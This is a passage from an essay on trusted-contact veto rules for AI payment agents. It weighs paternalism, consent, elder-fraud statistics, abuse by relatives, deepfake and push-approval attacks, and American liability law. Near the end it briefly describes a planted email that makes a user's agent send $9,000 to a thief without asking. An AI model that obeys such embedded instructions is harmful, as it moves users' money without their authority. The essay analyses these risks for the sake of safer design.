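A daughter who refuses to approve her 74-year-old mother's $9,000 payment may save her from a thief, but she also overrules an adult's decision about her own money. Philosophers call this paternalism. Gerald Dworkin defines it by three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*: one person interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without the other's consent, and only because he thinks it will be good for her.

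Most gatekeepers aren't paternalists under this definition. When the finance manager at Hill Roofing stops a clerk's payment, she is protecting the company, not the clerk. The daughter isn't a paternalist either when she blocks a payment by a thief who has her mother's phone, because her mother never wanted that payment. The objection applies mainly when a trusted contact vetoes something the user herself wants.

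### Soft and hard paternalism

The philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to walk across a damaged bridge. In Dworkin's version, the man speaks only Japanese, so nobody can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he does. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knows.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism. According to Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg thought a choice could fall short of voluntary if the person acted under threat, had an important fact wrong, was too upset to think clearly, or hadn't considered it carefully. A choice deserves protection if it is "voluntary enough," and the standard rises with the size of the possible harm and how hard it would be to reverse. This gives a moral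 reason for the tiers in an agent's rules. A $40 donation needs hardly any scrutiny, while an irreversible $9,000 transfer needs much more.

Dworkin also separates mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. Someone who jumps out of a window because he expects to float is wrong about a fact, while someone who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous has unusual values. Likewise, a mother who sends $9,000 to a man she wrongly believes works for her bank is mistaken about a fact. If she gives $9,000 to a grandson, knowing he will probably waste it, she has different values from her daughter. A soft paternalist could stop the payment to the fake banker but would have to allow the gift.

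### The objection in three premises

The case against a veto can be set out like this:

1. A competent adult may take risks with what is hers.
2. A third party with a veto will stop some risks that she has voluntarily chosen.
3. Stopping a voluntary choice of this kind wrongs her, even if it leaves her better off.

So a veto will wrong some of the people it is meant to protect.

Few people would deny the first premise, but the words "competent" and "what is hers" both limit it. The premise doesn't cover money in an account the mother shares with her husband. If her daughter would have to support her once her savings ran out, the daughter is also protecting herself, and her reasons are only partly paternalistic. Hoping to inherit the money doesn't give the daughter a similar reason to intervene, since it still belongs to her mother. Mill put the burden of proof on whoever interferes with an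 adult of sound mind, so the mother doesn't have to prove she is competent before she spends her money.

The third premise is more doubtful. *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005) describes the strictest form of Feinberg's view, in which a person's authority over her own life is all or nothing, so it makes no difference how large the harm is or how small the interference. Arneson calls this absolutism fanatical. A seat belt law and a religious government that dictates almost every important choice are both paternalistic, but the seat belt law takes away far less freedom. Arneson would interfere when the interference is slight and the harm enormous. He adds that people differ widely in how well they choose, often through no fault of their own, and that an absolute right looks more attractive if one forgets this.

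Arneson seems right about a one-day delay that might protect somebody's life savings. His argument gives less support to a permanent veto over every large payment, which restricts the person much more. He and Feinberg were also mainly debating criminal laws, which legislatures discuss in public and courts can review, whereas nobody reviews a daughter's decision to refuse a payment.

### What a deceived user has chosen

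One reply to the second premise is that a deceived user hasn't chosen the transaction that will take place. Feinberg's example is a person who reaches for poison, thinking it is table salt. Taking the shaker away doesn't frustrate his choice, because he never chose to eat poison. Similarly, the mother has chosen to protect her savings, but the transfer would give them to a thief. If someone has forged the roofer's invoice, she has chosen to pay Hill Roofing but would be paying a stranger.

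This works for fraudulent payments, but the daughter doesn't know in advance which ones those are. In the invented figures used earlier for the roof, 5% of such transfers are fraudulent, and the daughter refuses 80% of the fraudulent ones and 10% of the honest ones. In 1,000 transfers, she would refuse 40 frauds and 95 honest payments. About 70% of her refusals would overrule a choice her mother made with the facts right.

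A temporary hold deals with much of this problem. *Mill versus Paternalism* quotes Feinberg as allowing the state to stop people from harming themselves when they aren't really acting by choice, and to stop them briefly to find out whether they are. On that view, the daughter may stop the payment while she calls the roofer, but must release it once she knows the invoice is real. If she does, her mother faces 95 delays and no wrongful refusals.

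The harder case is a mother who hears the warning and rejects it. Her daughter says that banks never ask customers to move their savings to a "safe" account. The mother answers that the man on the phone told her to expect this warning. By Feinberg's standard, her choice still rests on a false belief, so a soft paternalist could keep stopping her. But a daughter could use the same reasoning to block an investment just because she is sure it will fail. It would be safer to limit the veto to cases where the mother is wrong about a fact that someone outside the family can check, such as whether the caller works for the bank. The daughter then couldn't veto an investment over what a share will be worth next year, since nobody can know that for certain.

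Some people would object even to that. Arneson points out that a country's right to govern itself includes the right to base its policies on delusions, and asks why a person's right should be any narrower. He doesn't defend this view himself, but it fits a recognizable kind of person, one who would rather be cheated now and then than have her children supervise her spending. A company that respected her would let her refuse to name a contact.

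### Ulysses at the mast

If the mother agreed to her daughter's veto, Dworkin's second condition no longer seems to hold. But she agreed in March and objects in October. In Homer, Ulysses gives this kind of advance consent so that he can hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and ignore him if he begs for release.

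This was a good arrangement because Ulysses knew what the danger was and roughly when it would come, the crew couldn't hear the song and so couldn't be tempted by it, and the arrangement ended when the ship had passed. A daughter who has never spoken to the caller is in much the same position as the crew. But her mother can't predict when a scam will start and won't recognize it when it does, so the daughter's veto has no natural end.

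Psychiatry has a modern version, the self-binding directive. A person with an episodic illness writes, while well, that doctors should admit or treat her during a future episode even if she refuses. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, notes that she can't revoke the directive in the circumstances she wrote it for. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008, according to van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), who interviewed Dutch patients and professionals about them.

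*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of three European countries, describes strict rules in the Netherlands. An independent physician must confirm that the person can make the decision when she writes the directive. The directive must state what will trigger treatment, what the treatment will be, its maximum length, and when it must stop. Authorization to act on it can take more than four weeks, which makes it of little use in a crisis. An agent's approval rule could include similar terms, but the slow checks would have to happen when the rule is set up, not when a payment is waiting.

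### What people with bipolar disorder think of being overruled

The largest survey of patients' views suggests that many want this kind of protection. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyzed answers from 932 people who reported a professional diagnosis. Of these, 77% thought a self-binding statement was definitely or probably a good idea, 13% were neutral, and 10% were against it.

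The researchers then studied the reasons that 565 participants gave in writing. Of these people, 82% were in favor, 12% against and 7% undecided. Among the supporters, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking. Some said they became a different person, whose wishes they didn't want anyone to follow. Among the 65 opponents, about half raised practical problems, such as a directive that no longer matched their views. Another 40% argued that their thinking during an episode was still valid, and one wrote, "my family are very controlling."

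People who had already been involuntarily detained were not especially hostile. They made up 36% of the supporters and 25% of the opponents, although the 25% represents only 16 people.

The survey may overstate support. Only 5.6% of the people on a charity's mailing list completed it, and those who did were mostly white, female and well educated. The question also began with the statement that some people think the idea is good. Even if the true figure were much lower, a large group of patients would still want others to overrule them in some circumstances.

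Their reason, that they knew from past episodes how illness changes their thinking, applies poorly to payments. The mother on the phone with a scammer may be thinking as clearly as ever but relying on false information. If she has never fallen for a scam before, she also can't describe in advance what it will be like. The survey best supports a veto for users who have such experience, for example someone who spends recklessly during manic episodes and wants her agent to need her brother's approval then.

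### Whether an earlier self may bind a later one

The same question arises whenever people restrict their own future choices. *The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy* (Long, 2025) considers hypothetical drugs that would keep people from returning to a former partner, and reviews two general objections to binding oneself.

The bioethicist Dan Brock called binding one's later self a "tyranny of the present." Running one's own life includes being able to change one's mind, so an earlier self should not take that ability away from a later self who is thinking normally. Long replies that binding oneself is also a way of running one's life, since it helps a person keep to what she has decided, and that every choice closes off later ones. The second point is a weak defense of a veto, because a woman who spends $9,000 on a cruise can't spend it on her roof, but she hasn't given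 another person the power to refuse her.

Mill objected that the later self knows more. Long answers that more information doesn't always bring better judgment, because people give too much weight to whatever happened last. Long is right about the payment to the scammer, since the mother has mostly gained false beliefs from two weeks of contact. But Mill's objection holds when she wants to pay a real roofer, because she now knows that rain is coming through the ceiling, which she didn't know when she set up the rule in a dry spring.

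It also matters whether the later self can still make the decision. Long contrasts instructions for medical care, which apply once a patient can no longer decide, with gamblers' agreements to be turned away by casinos, which bind people who still can. The mother's arrangement is closer to the gambler's. Medical ethicists are cautious about such cases. *Consent in flux*, a 2026 paper on brain implants, notes that advance directives generally don't bind a competent patient who has since changed her mind. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?*, on transplants from animals to people, says the cases that justify a Ulysses contract are typically those where the person expects a period of impaired judgment.

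The decision to bind oneself can also be rash. A mother might give her daughter a veto the morning after a friend lost everything, and regret it within a month. So advance consent can justify refusing a particular payment while the facts are in dispute, but not keeping the daughter in place for long after her mother has calmly decided, on several occasions, to remove her.

Later gratitude for an interference does not amount to consent. Arneson explains that, for a soft paternalist like Feinberg, an interference is no less paternalistic because the person is expected to approve of it later. A daughter who tells her mother "you'll thank me one day" may be right, but she is still overruling her mother.

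### Consent under pressure

Feinberg's test applies to the consent as well as to the payment. If the daughter says she will stop bringing the grandchildren unless her mother signs, the signature is weak evidence of what the mother wants. Ordinary persuasion does not undermine consent in this way. Nor does a daughter's refusal to manage her mother's bills without some say over large payments, because she is only setting terms for her own work.

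The line between persuasion and pressure is hard to see from outside. Patients and professionals in the countries Scholten and colleagues compared worried about undue influence from relatives and clinicians. Scholten and colleagues suggest involving someone the patient trusts, or a neutral person such as a peer support worker, when she writes the directive. A trusted relative wouldn't help if that relative was the one applying the pressure. For an agent, the neutral person could be a bank employee who speaks to the mother alone for ten minutes.

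A clerk can't freely refuse her employer's approval rules, but the company doesn't need her consent to control its own money. It would need consent if it offered staff a free AI agent for private use and required the personnel department's approval for large personal purchases "for their financial well-being." An employee who accepts that arrangement has consented to it if she could just as easily use another agent, but not if she thinks a refusal would count against her at her next review.

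### The Edward Jones freeze

A dispute in Dallas shows how hard it can be to tell protection from insult. Larry Williams, an 86-year-old former IBM salesman, had kept his money at the brokerage Edward Jones for two decades and had about $3 million there. He asked to withdraw some of it to help relatives in distress, pay $10,000 to the tax authorities, cover monthly bills, and keep a reserve for emergencies. Drawing on the Dallas Morning News, Cohen (2026) reports in *Edward Jones backs senior protection rules after $3 million account freeze* that advisers questioned his mental state and asked for seven documents to prove his identity. He produced six, and the firm then locked him out under Rule 2165, FINRA's rule on holds for older customers.

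Williams complained that the firm's staff had treated his age as evidence of dementia and decided they had to take control of him. They reportedly also raised the possibility that his family was exploiting him or that he was sending money to terrorists. He has since begun moving his account to Merrill Lynch.

Edward Jones responded that it follows the safeguards the industry requires before it pays out money. Mike Duff, who directs the firm's protection of older clients, declined to discuss Williams but said the firm generally looks for a sudden change in how a client withdraws or invests, signs of declining capacity, or a new person who takes over the conversation. He said age is a factor but wouldn't be the only one.

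The firm's worry was plausible. A man who suddenly wants a lot of money for relatives in trouble may be generous, or a relative may be manipulating him, and the request would look the same either way. Even if the firm had stronger evidence, it could hardly defend itself by publishing its doubts about a customer's mind, so outsiders can't tell whether the hold was a mistake.

The way Edward Jones carried out the hold is easier to criticize. A soft paternalist may stop a payment to find out whether the customer is acting voluntarily, but proof of identity can't settle that. A seventh document would have confirmed Larry Williams's identity, which doesn't appear to have been the main worry. The firm would have learned more by talking to his trusted contact, if he had named one, or to the relatives he wanted to help. It could also have treated his requests separately. An exploiter gains nothing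 from a payment sent directly to the tax authorities, so only the money for his family needed a closer look.

Williams's decision to leave isn't evidence for either side, since a man under someone else's influence might leave just as quickly. But it shows that a clumsy hold can drive a client away. If Williams really is in danger, nobody who has known him for 20 years will be watching the account, and Merrill Lynch may not have the same doubts.

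### Supported decision-making

Disability law offers an alternative to overruling people's decisions. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities guarantees equal recognition before the law. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities interprets this to mean that states must abolish substitute decision-making and provide support instead. Under supported decision-making, a person can choose someone she trusts to explain things and help her communicate, but she makes the decision herself. The committee would change the standard from her "best interests" to her "will and preferences". It also wants safeguards against undue influence, which it recognizes by signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation. Those safeguards must still respect her right to take risks and make mistakes.

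For the roof payment, the daughter would go through the invoice with her mother, suggest calling the roofer on the old number, and sit beside her during the call. Her mother would then decide whether to pay. This avoids the objection from paternalism almost entirely, but it fails if the mother is determined to send the money, which is the situation a veto is meant to handle.

The committee treats an arrangement as substitute decision-making if it meets any one of three conditions: the law removes a person's power to make even a single decision, someone else can appoint the decision-maker against the person's will, or the decision-maker follows what he believes to be the person's objective best interests. One condition is enough because the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2018) corrected the comment, replacing "and" with "or." The daughter's veto avoids the first two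 conditions if her mother chose her as a contact in the app and can remove her. It meets the third if the daughter refuses the payment because she thinks she knows best. The comment is about the duties of states, so it applies to a private setting in an app only by analogy.

The committee hasn't softened its position. A compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025) includes the committee's concern that Finland still had many disabled people under guardianship and had done too little to replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making. Gergel and colleagues see their survey as a challenge to this position, because so many of the people the position is supposed to protect wanted others to overrule them when they were ill.

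The committee does support planning in advance, as long as the person herself decides when the plan takes effect and nobody has to judge her mental capacity first. The instruction "Ask my daughter before paying anyone new more than $500" fits that condition well. It depends only on the payee and the amount, so it doesn't raise the kind of doubts about the mother's mind that offended Williams.

The standard of will and preferences also helps the daughter decide. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes overruling someone because she is mistaken by her own values from overruling her by a standard outside them. A daughter may know that her mother has always helped her grandson and always will, while a stranger at a brokerage sees only an unusual withdrawal. The daughter may know her mother's values and still not apply them, so it would help if the mother wrote down a few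 examples of payments she would want to make even if they looked foolish.

### Whether the user can still act without the agent

Another reply is that a veto over the agent hardly limits the user, because she can still make the payment herself in her bank's app. On that view, the daughter's refusal is close to a nudge. The economist Richard Thaler and the law professor Cass Sunstein use that word for a change in how a choice is presented that forbids no option and doesn't significantly alter people's incentives.

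For many users, that is correct. If paying by hand takes five minutes, a refusal means the mother loses five minutes and has an awkward conversation. But people use agents partly for things they find difficult. A user who is blind or has a severe tremor may rely on the agent because the bank's app is nearly unusable for her, and someone who has used an agent for three years may no longer remember her password. If the payment is due that night and the branch opens in the morning, being free to pay in person doesn't help. The veto would also be much harder to get around if the bank itself required the daughter's approval.

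A company could test how free users are to act without the agent by asking a sample of them to make a small payment without it. If four in ten can't do so within an hour, the company shouldn't describe its veto as a minor inconvenience.

The easier it is for the mother to pay by hand, the less the veto limits her freedom, but the easier it also is for a scammer to talk her through the same steps. Some protection remains, because the bank may show its own warning and every extra step gives her time to think. But a veto that leaves her entirely free to pay cannot reliably stop her if she is determined to send the scammer money.

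### Safeguards that each argument requires

A company that offers a veto will probably rely on several of these arguments at once. Each one justifies the veto only under certain conditions:

| If the justification is that | The arrangement needs |
|---|---|
| The user may be deceived | A short hold, a stated reason that she can check, and release once the facts support her |
| She agreed in advance | A private conversation when she signs up, specific triggers, and an end date |
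| She can pay without the agent | A route she can use alone and before the payment is due |
| She keeps the final decision | An explanation she understands, and a contact who can advise but not refuse |

These conditions can conflict. Advance consent works against a scammer only if the mother can't cancel it during his phone call, but a competent adult who has changed her mind shouldn't have to wait long. A delay of two or three days before a cancellation takes effect is a reasonable compromise.

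The consent should also expire after a year unless she renews it, because people in the bipolar survey worried about directives that no longer matched their wishes. If it expired without anyone noticing, she would be unprotected, so the agent should remind her a few weeks beforehand and ask, without her daughter in the room, whether she wants to renew it.

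## The approver as a target and as a threat

When a mother names her daughter as an approver, she adds one more person whom a thief can deceive, pressure or impersonate. The daughter could also be dishonest. A gatekeeper brings the same risks to a company. The damage a dishonest or deceived approver can do depends mostly on which power she holds.

If a mother names her daughter as a contact who only receives notice, the daughter learns when money moves but can't control it. As an adviser, she can talk her mother out of a sound payment or into a foolish one, which she could also do without the role. With a veto, a dishonest daughter can block legitimate payments, but she can't send herself money because her mother must also approve every payment. A thief who deceives or impersonates the daughter removes the protection of her veto, but he still needs the mother's approval, as he did before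 she named a contact. If the daughter can release payments alone, she can both obstruct and steal, and a thief who controls her phone can take money without anyone else's approval.

A contact with only a veto can generally obstruct but not steal. They can still profit by demanding money or property in exchange for approval. A son might agree to approve his mother's payment to a roofer only after she signs her car over to him. A finance manager could likewise hold up a supplier's invoice until the supplier paid her a bribe.

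The rule also fails if the contact can act as the user. Levy and Schneier (2020), in *Privacy threats in intimate relationships*, point out that security designers tend to assume that attacker and victim live apart. Relatives often share a home, know each other's passwords and can reach each other's devices. In a survey that Levy and Schneier cite, 31% of participants admitted looking through someone else's phone without permission in the past year. A son who lives with his mother and set up her agent may be able to give both approvals himself, so he could release payments alone even though the rule was meant to give him only a veto.

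### Theft by people the victim knows

American banks and money transfer companies must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, read a random sample of 1,051 reports about the exploitation of older people, filed between April 2013 and September 2017. CFPB's *Suspicious Activity Reports on Elder Financial Exploitation* (2019) gives these results:

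| Suspect | Share of reports | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 51% | $17,000 | $8,500 |
| Anyone the victim knew | 36% | $50,200 | $23,200 |
| Family member | 25% | $42,700 | $24,900 |
| Fiduciary | 7% | $83,600 | $33,800 |
| Caregiver outside the family | 4% | $57,800 | $21,800 |

The last three rows overlap, and all are part of the 36%. Carlin and colleagues mistakenly give 36% as the share for family alone. About 14% of reports didn't make the relationship clear. An adult child was a suspect in 62% of the family cases, according to the CFPB's *Elder Financial Exploitation Suspicious Activity Reports* (2019), a set of slides on the study.

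A fiduciary is someone with legal authority to manage another person's money, such as a daughter with power of attorney. Fiduciaries are the closest match in the table to a contact who can release payments alone, and they caused the largest losses. Wealth may explain some of the difference, since people with more savings have more reason to appoint a fiduciary. But the larger losses also fit the argument that the danger comes from authority to act alone.

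Suspicious activity also lasted longer when the suspect was a family member, averaging 197 days compared with 120 days across all reports. A relative who takes $300 a week would never trigger an approval rule for payments above $500, so the user would also need a limit on total payments.

The share of suspects who were strangers to the victim depends heavily on who filed the report. Victims knew 66% of suspects in reports from banks and credit unions, but only 2% in reports from money transfer companies. Money transfer companies filed 15% of all reports in 2013 and 58% in 2017, so a sample from an earlier year would have shown a larger share of suspects the victim knew. For an agent connected to a bank account, the figure from banks and credit unions may be more relevant.

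Newer reports contain far more scams. FinCEN's *Elder Financial Exploitation* covers 155,415 reports filed between June 2022 and June 2023. About 80% concerned scams by strangers and 20% theft by someone the victim trusted. Adult children were the suspects in nearly 40% of the thefts. The median amount was $33,499 for scams and $23,762 for thefts, the reverse of the CFPB's pattern. However, FinCEN's amounts include failed attempts, while the CFPB's averages cover only money that older people lost. FinCEN also warns that scams may not be more common than theft, since banks may just detect and report them more often. According to AARP's *Older Americans recognize fraud as costly but still underestimate the losses*, the FBI put the average loss among people aged 60 and over at $83,000 for 2024. That average comes from complaints about internet crime, which people would rarely file against a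 family member.

Reported cases may understate exploitation by relatives, whom victims are reluctant to report. According to AARP (2023), 87.5% of older people exploited by someone they know never tell the authorities, compared with a third of those exploited by strangers. After correcting for this, AARP estimates that older Americans lose $28.3 billion a year, including $20.3 billion (72%) to people they know.

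A rough calculation suggests that much of that 72% comes from the correction for unreported cases. If only one in eight victims reports an acquaintance and two in three report a stranger, each reported case stands for eight cases in the first group and one and a half in the second. Dividing AARP's totals by these numbers leaves $2.5 billion for acquaintances and $5.3 billion for strangers, so acquaintances account for only about a third of reported losses. If 75% of acquaintances' victims didn't report them, instead of 87.5%, the corrected share would be 56%. Nobody can measure underreporting very precisely, so it is safer to conclude that relatives and acquaintances take a large part of the money, possibly most of it.

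These figures describe suspects in cases of exploitation, so they don't show that a typical daughter is likely to steal. Most older people are not victims. One survey that the CFPB cites found that relatives or caregivers had exploited 5.2% of older adults. At that rate, a company with 100,000 users over 60 would have about 5,200 such victims and wouldn't know which users they were. The exploiters would also have a good reason to volunteer as trusted contacts. But excluding relatives would remove many of the people best placed to help. *Financial Exploitation Prevention Among Older Adults With Dementia in Rural Michigan* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which tested a program for family caregivers, notes that caregivers sometimes exploit the person in their care but also play a crucial part in detecting fraud.

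Suppose, using the CFPB's averages, that contacts stop one $17,000 scam a year for every 100 users, saving $170 per user. If the power to release payments alone leads one contact in 295 to take the average $50,200, the whole saving is lost. A veto would stop the same scams without giving contacts the same temptation to steal.

Professionals may be safer than relatives in this respect. Financial advisers, for example, gain nothing from delaying a client's payment and could lose their licenses for misusing the power to do so. Carlin and colleagues found no rise in regulatory actions against advisers after American states gave them that power.

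### What a controlling partner could do with a veto

An abusive partner often wants control as much as money, so a power that can't be used to steal may still be very attractive to him. In *Shortchanged*, Bhattacharya, Lee and colleagues (2024) searched 2.7 million consumer complaints to the CFPB for financial abuse by current and former partners. Using keyword searches, a language model that groups similar texts, and their own reading, they found 464 complaints from 2015 to 2022. In 186 of these, the abuser had opened an account in the complainant's name. In 141, he had failed to meet a financial duty, such as paying child support. In only four had he restricted the complainant's access to an account.

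These counts don't measure how common each kind of abuse is, because few victims complain to a federal agency and the search found only complaints that resembled known cases. The details of individual complaints are more useful. One person needed a former husband's signature before a lender would accept any documents about a shared debt. He refused to sign, although the debt was damaging his credit record too. He effectively had a veto, and a designer can't assume that contacts will use one only when they profit from it.

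Other complainants described partners who monitored information or cut off access to it. Some abusers made sure that only they received the bank's alerts about a joint account. One woman, whose husband controlled all their money, repeatedly tried to access her account so she could hire a lawyer.

Approval power would make this kind of control easier. Suppose a woman asks her agent to pay a $2,000 deposit to a divorce lawyer, and her husband is her trusted contact. If he only had access to their joint account, he might notice the payment a week later, but as an approver he learns about it beforehand and can stop it. Even if he were only notified, he would learn that she plans to leave. The approval rules should therefore exempt some payments, such as rent, medicine, travel and legal help, and the contact should get no message about them. A scammer could pose as a lawyer to exploit this, so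 the exemption would need a limit on the amount and a check that the firm exists.

Levy and Schneier describe a Saudi government website that let men grant or deny women under their guardianship permission to travel, and that texted a man if one of them tried to board a plane. Since 2019, Saudi Arabia has allowed women aged 21 and over to travel without a guardian's permission. Guardians got this power from the law, whereas users choose their own trusted contacts. But a woman who is afraid of her husband may not feel free to leave him off the list.

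### Impersonation and the Arup fraud

A thief can impersonate the approver and answer requests in her name, or impersonate someone she trusts and persuade her to approve. Signing approvals with a key on her own phone makes the first attack harder but does not protect against the second, because she signs the approval herself.

The British engineering company Arup lost about $25 million to an attack of the second kind. In early 2024, an employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer, and suspected fraud. The employee then joined a video meeting where everyone else was an AI deepfake that looked and sounded like the chief financial officer or another colleague. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million.

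The employee was right to be suspicious but dropped the suspicion because of the meeting. Seeing several familiar faces probably felt like hearing the same story from several people, but one group of thieves had produced them all. This is a common-cause failure, like the tampered display at Bybit. A second approver who joined the same meeting would have seen the same false evidence. The fraud would probably have ended before the first transfer if a second approver had phoned the finance chief on a number from the company directory.

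The 15 transfers also suggest that adding approval requests is a poor safeguard, because an approver who believes the story will believe it each time. Requiring one outside check when the total passes a limit would be better than asking the same deceived person about each transfer.

Families face a cheaper version of the fraud, in which a thief imitates a mother's voice and calls her daughter to ask her to approve a payment. In December 2024, the FBI recommended that families agree on a secret word to verify each other's identity. It also advises people to hang up and call back on a number they already have. Calling back is the stronger protection, because someone under stress may forget the word or reveal it. Neither helps if a scammer has deceived the real mother, because she will confirm that she wants the payment.

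An AI agent adds the risk that an approver will see a misleading account of what the agent is about to do.

### Pressure through repeated requests

An attacker can also send an approver the same request repeatedly until she gives in. Unlike approval fatigue, this pressure is deliberate. In September 2022, Uber reported that a contractor had received repeated requests to approve a login and eventually accepted one, which let an attacker into the company's internal systems.

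Persistence works even against a fairly careful person. If the daughter has a 3% chance of wrongly accepting each request, and each decision is independent, a thief who sends 20 requests succeeds 46% of the time (1 − 0.97²⁰). Limiting him to two requests reduces that to 6%. Real decisions aren't independent, because the twentieth request might make her suspicious, or it might arrive at 3 a.m. when she only wants the phone to stop buzzing.

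The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on these attacks in October 2022. It prefers login methods that resist phishing, such as security keys, which don't rely on a person tapping "approve." For organizations that can't switch yet, CISA recommends number matching, where the person must type a number from the login screen into her phone. Someone who didn't start the login doesn't have the number, so she can't approve the login by reflex.

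If number matching displayed the number on the mother's screen, the daughter would have to call her to get it, and so would hear her voice before approving anything. That would help against a remote thief, but not against the caller posing as the bank's fraud department, since the mother would willingly read the number to her daughter. Number matching would also slow every legitimate approval, so it suits a $9,000 transfer better than a $600 one.

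The pressure can come from the user as well. A mother coached by a scammer may ring her daughter five times in an afternoon, and no limit on notifications will prevent that. A rule that a refused payment can't be resubmitted until the next day would help, because the daughter could truthfully say that she can't approve it now. In a company, the pressure usually comes from superiors. An employee may break a rule to avoid angering a director, so the company should put in writing that nobody, including the chief executive, can waive the call-back.

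### Defenses and their costs

Each of these threats has a reasonable defense, and each defense makes something else worse:

| Threat | Defense | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The contact steals | She has only a veto, and the user must also approve | She can't pay the bills when the user is ill |
| The contact blocks honest payments | A second contact can release them, if the user also approves | A thief has to fool only one of the two |
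| Someone impersonates the user, a contact or a manager | A call-back to a number known beforehand | A few minutes per payment, and a delay if nobody answers |
| Someone keeps repeating a request | A refusal lasts until the next day | The user has to wait if the refusal was a mistake |
| A thief adds or replaces a contact | A new contact gets no power for several days | The user may have no approver in the meantime |
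| The contact abuses the role | A private way to remove him | Trained staff, and some misuse by scammers |

When a user has two contacts, a rule that protects better against theft makes obstruction easier. Suppose that 5% of contacts would block honest payments out of spite, that each contact would approve 20% of fraudulent ones, and that the two act independently. With a single contact, 5% of users would have honest payments blocked. If both contacts must approve, only 4% of frauds get through, but almost 10% of users would have honest payments blocked. If either contact's approval is enough, that share falls to 0.25%, but 36% of frauds get through. Requiring both approvals therefore suits a user who fears scammers, while accepting either suits one who fears that her own family will block her payments. Neither rule works well when the contacts are quarreling with each other, as siblings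 might over an inheritance.

Changes of contact are harder to protect. Delaying a removal and telling the contact immediately helps against a scammer, but if a husband is using his veto to keep his wife from leaving, the delay prolongs his control and the message may put her in danger. Levy and Schneier report that advocates sometimes advise victims not to cut off an abuser's digital access, since he may turn to other kinds of abuse. They criticize Apple for telling people when someone stops sharing a location with them. ChatGPT's notification to a removed trusted contact carries a similar risk.

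One solution is to let users replace the contact's veto with temporary checks by the company. A user would ask privately and speak alone to a trained employee. The veto would end that day, and for the next few weeks the company would hold large payments to new payees for two days while its staff checked them. A wife whose husband was her contact could then pay her lawyer without his approval. If a scammer persuaded a mother to remove her daughter as contact, staff would still check large payments to him during those weeks. The company would have to pay for the staff, and some deceived users would still get their payments through, because a stranger may be less able than a daughter to convince them that they are being scammed.

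The employee who takes the request must not contact the person the user wants to remove. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that bank staff often told people to take the matter up with their abuser. The form shouldn't ask the user to declare that she is a victim. Only one of the 464 complainants used the words "financial abuse," so a button with that label would miss nearly everyone who needs it. "Change who helps me, without telling them" would be a better label.

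The removal is hard to keep secret. A husband who used to receive three requests a month will notice when they stop. The company could keep sending him requests that have no effect, but that would deceive him, and an honest daughter in the same position would think she was still protecting her mother. An approval arrangement that expires every year gives the user a safer excuse, because she can let it lapse and blame the app. Levy and Schneier likewise suggest periodically asking people whether their sharing settings still suit them. But a woman who needs to leave in March can't wait for an arrangement that expires in November, so the company would still need the private route for her.

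## Liability and privacy when someone else approves

Suppose the daughter approved the $9,000 transfer and the money went to a thief. The loss could fall on her mother, the daughter herself, the bank or the company that runs the AI agent. If the money came from Hill Roofing's account, it could also fall on the employer. Wrong refusals cost money too, because rain can ruin a ceiling while a real roofer waits for his payment. Under American law, the loss would probably fall as follows:

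| What happened | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief sent the money from the mother's stolen phone | The bank, except for the first $50 to $500 |
| A caller persuaded the mother to send it | The mother |
| A planted email made her agent send it | Unsettled, though many banks will say the mother |
| The daughter blocked a real roofer and rain ruined the ceiling | The mother, unless the daughter broke a legal duty to her |
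| A clerk's agent sent Hill Roofing's money to a thief | Usually Hill Roofing |

The AI company isn't the likely loser in any of these cases, though whoever bears the loss could try to sue it.

### When a bank must refund a transfer

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, cover most electronic payments from personal accounts. Traditional wire transfers mostly fall under other rules. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it.

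The customer's share of the loss from an unauthorized transfer depends on how quickly she reports the problem. According to *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025), she loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning that someone has stolen her card, code or other means of access, and at most $500 if she takes longer. Her losses are unlimited only for transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first theft, and only if an earlier report would have prevented them. So the mother would normally recover at least $8,500 of a single $9,000 theft, but she could lose all of a second one months later if she hadn't reported the first. Carelessness, such as writing her PIN on her card, doesn't raise these limits.

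Regulation E limits a bank customer's liability for unauthorized transfers but not for authorized ones, so her loss depends on who started the transfer. If a caller posing as her bank tricks her into reading out a login code and then sends $9,000 himself, the transfer is unauthorized and she loses $50. If he tells her the same lies and she sends the money herself, the transfer is authorized and she loses the full $9,000.

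### Payments an AI agent makes with the user's login

Suppose the mother has given her agent access to her bank account, and a planted email makes it send $9,000 to a thief without asking her. It is hard to say who started this transfer.

The bank can argue that she did, using the agent as a tool. The American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of court-made law, supports this view. It treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. The bank can also argue that she gave the agent's provider access to her account. If a customer gives someone her card or code, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorized until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. The official commentary on Regulation E applies this rule even to a relative or co-worker who goes beyond what she allowed.

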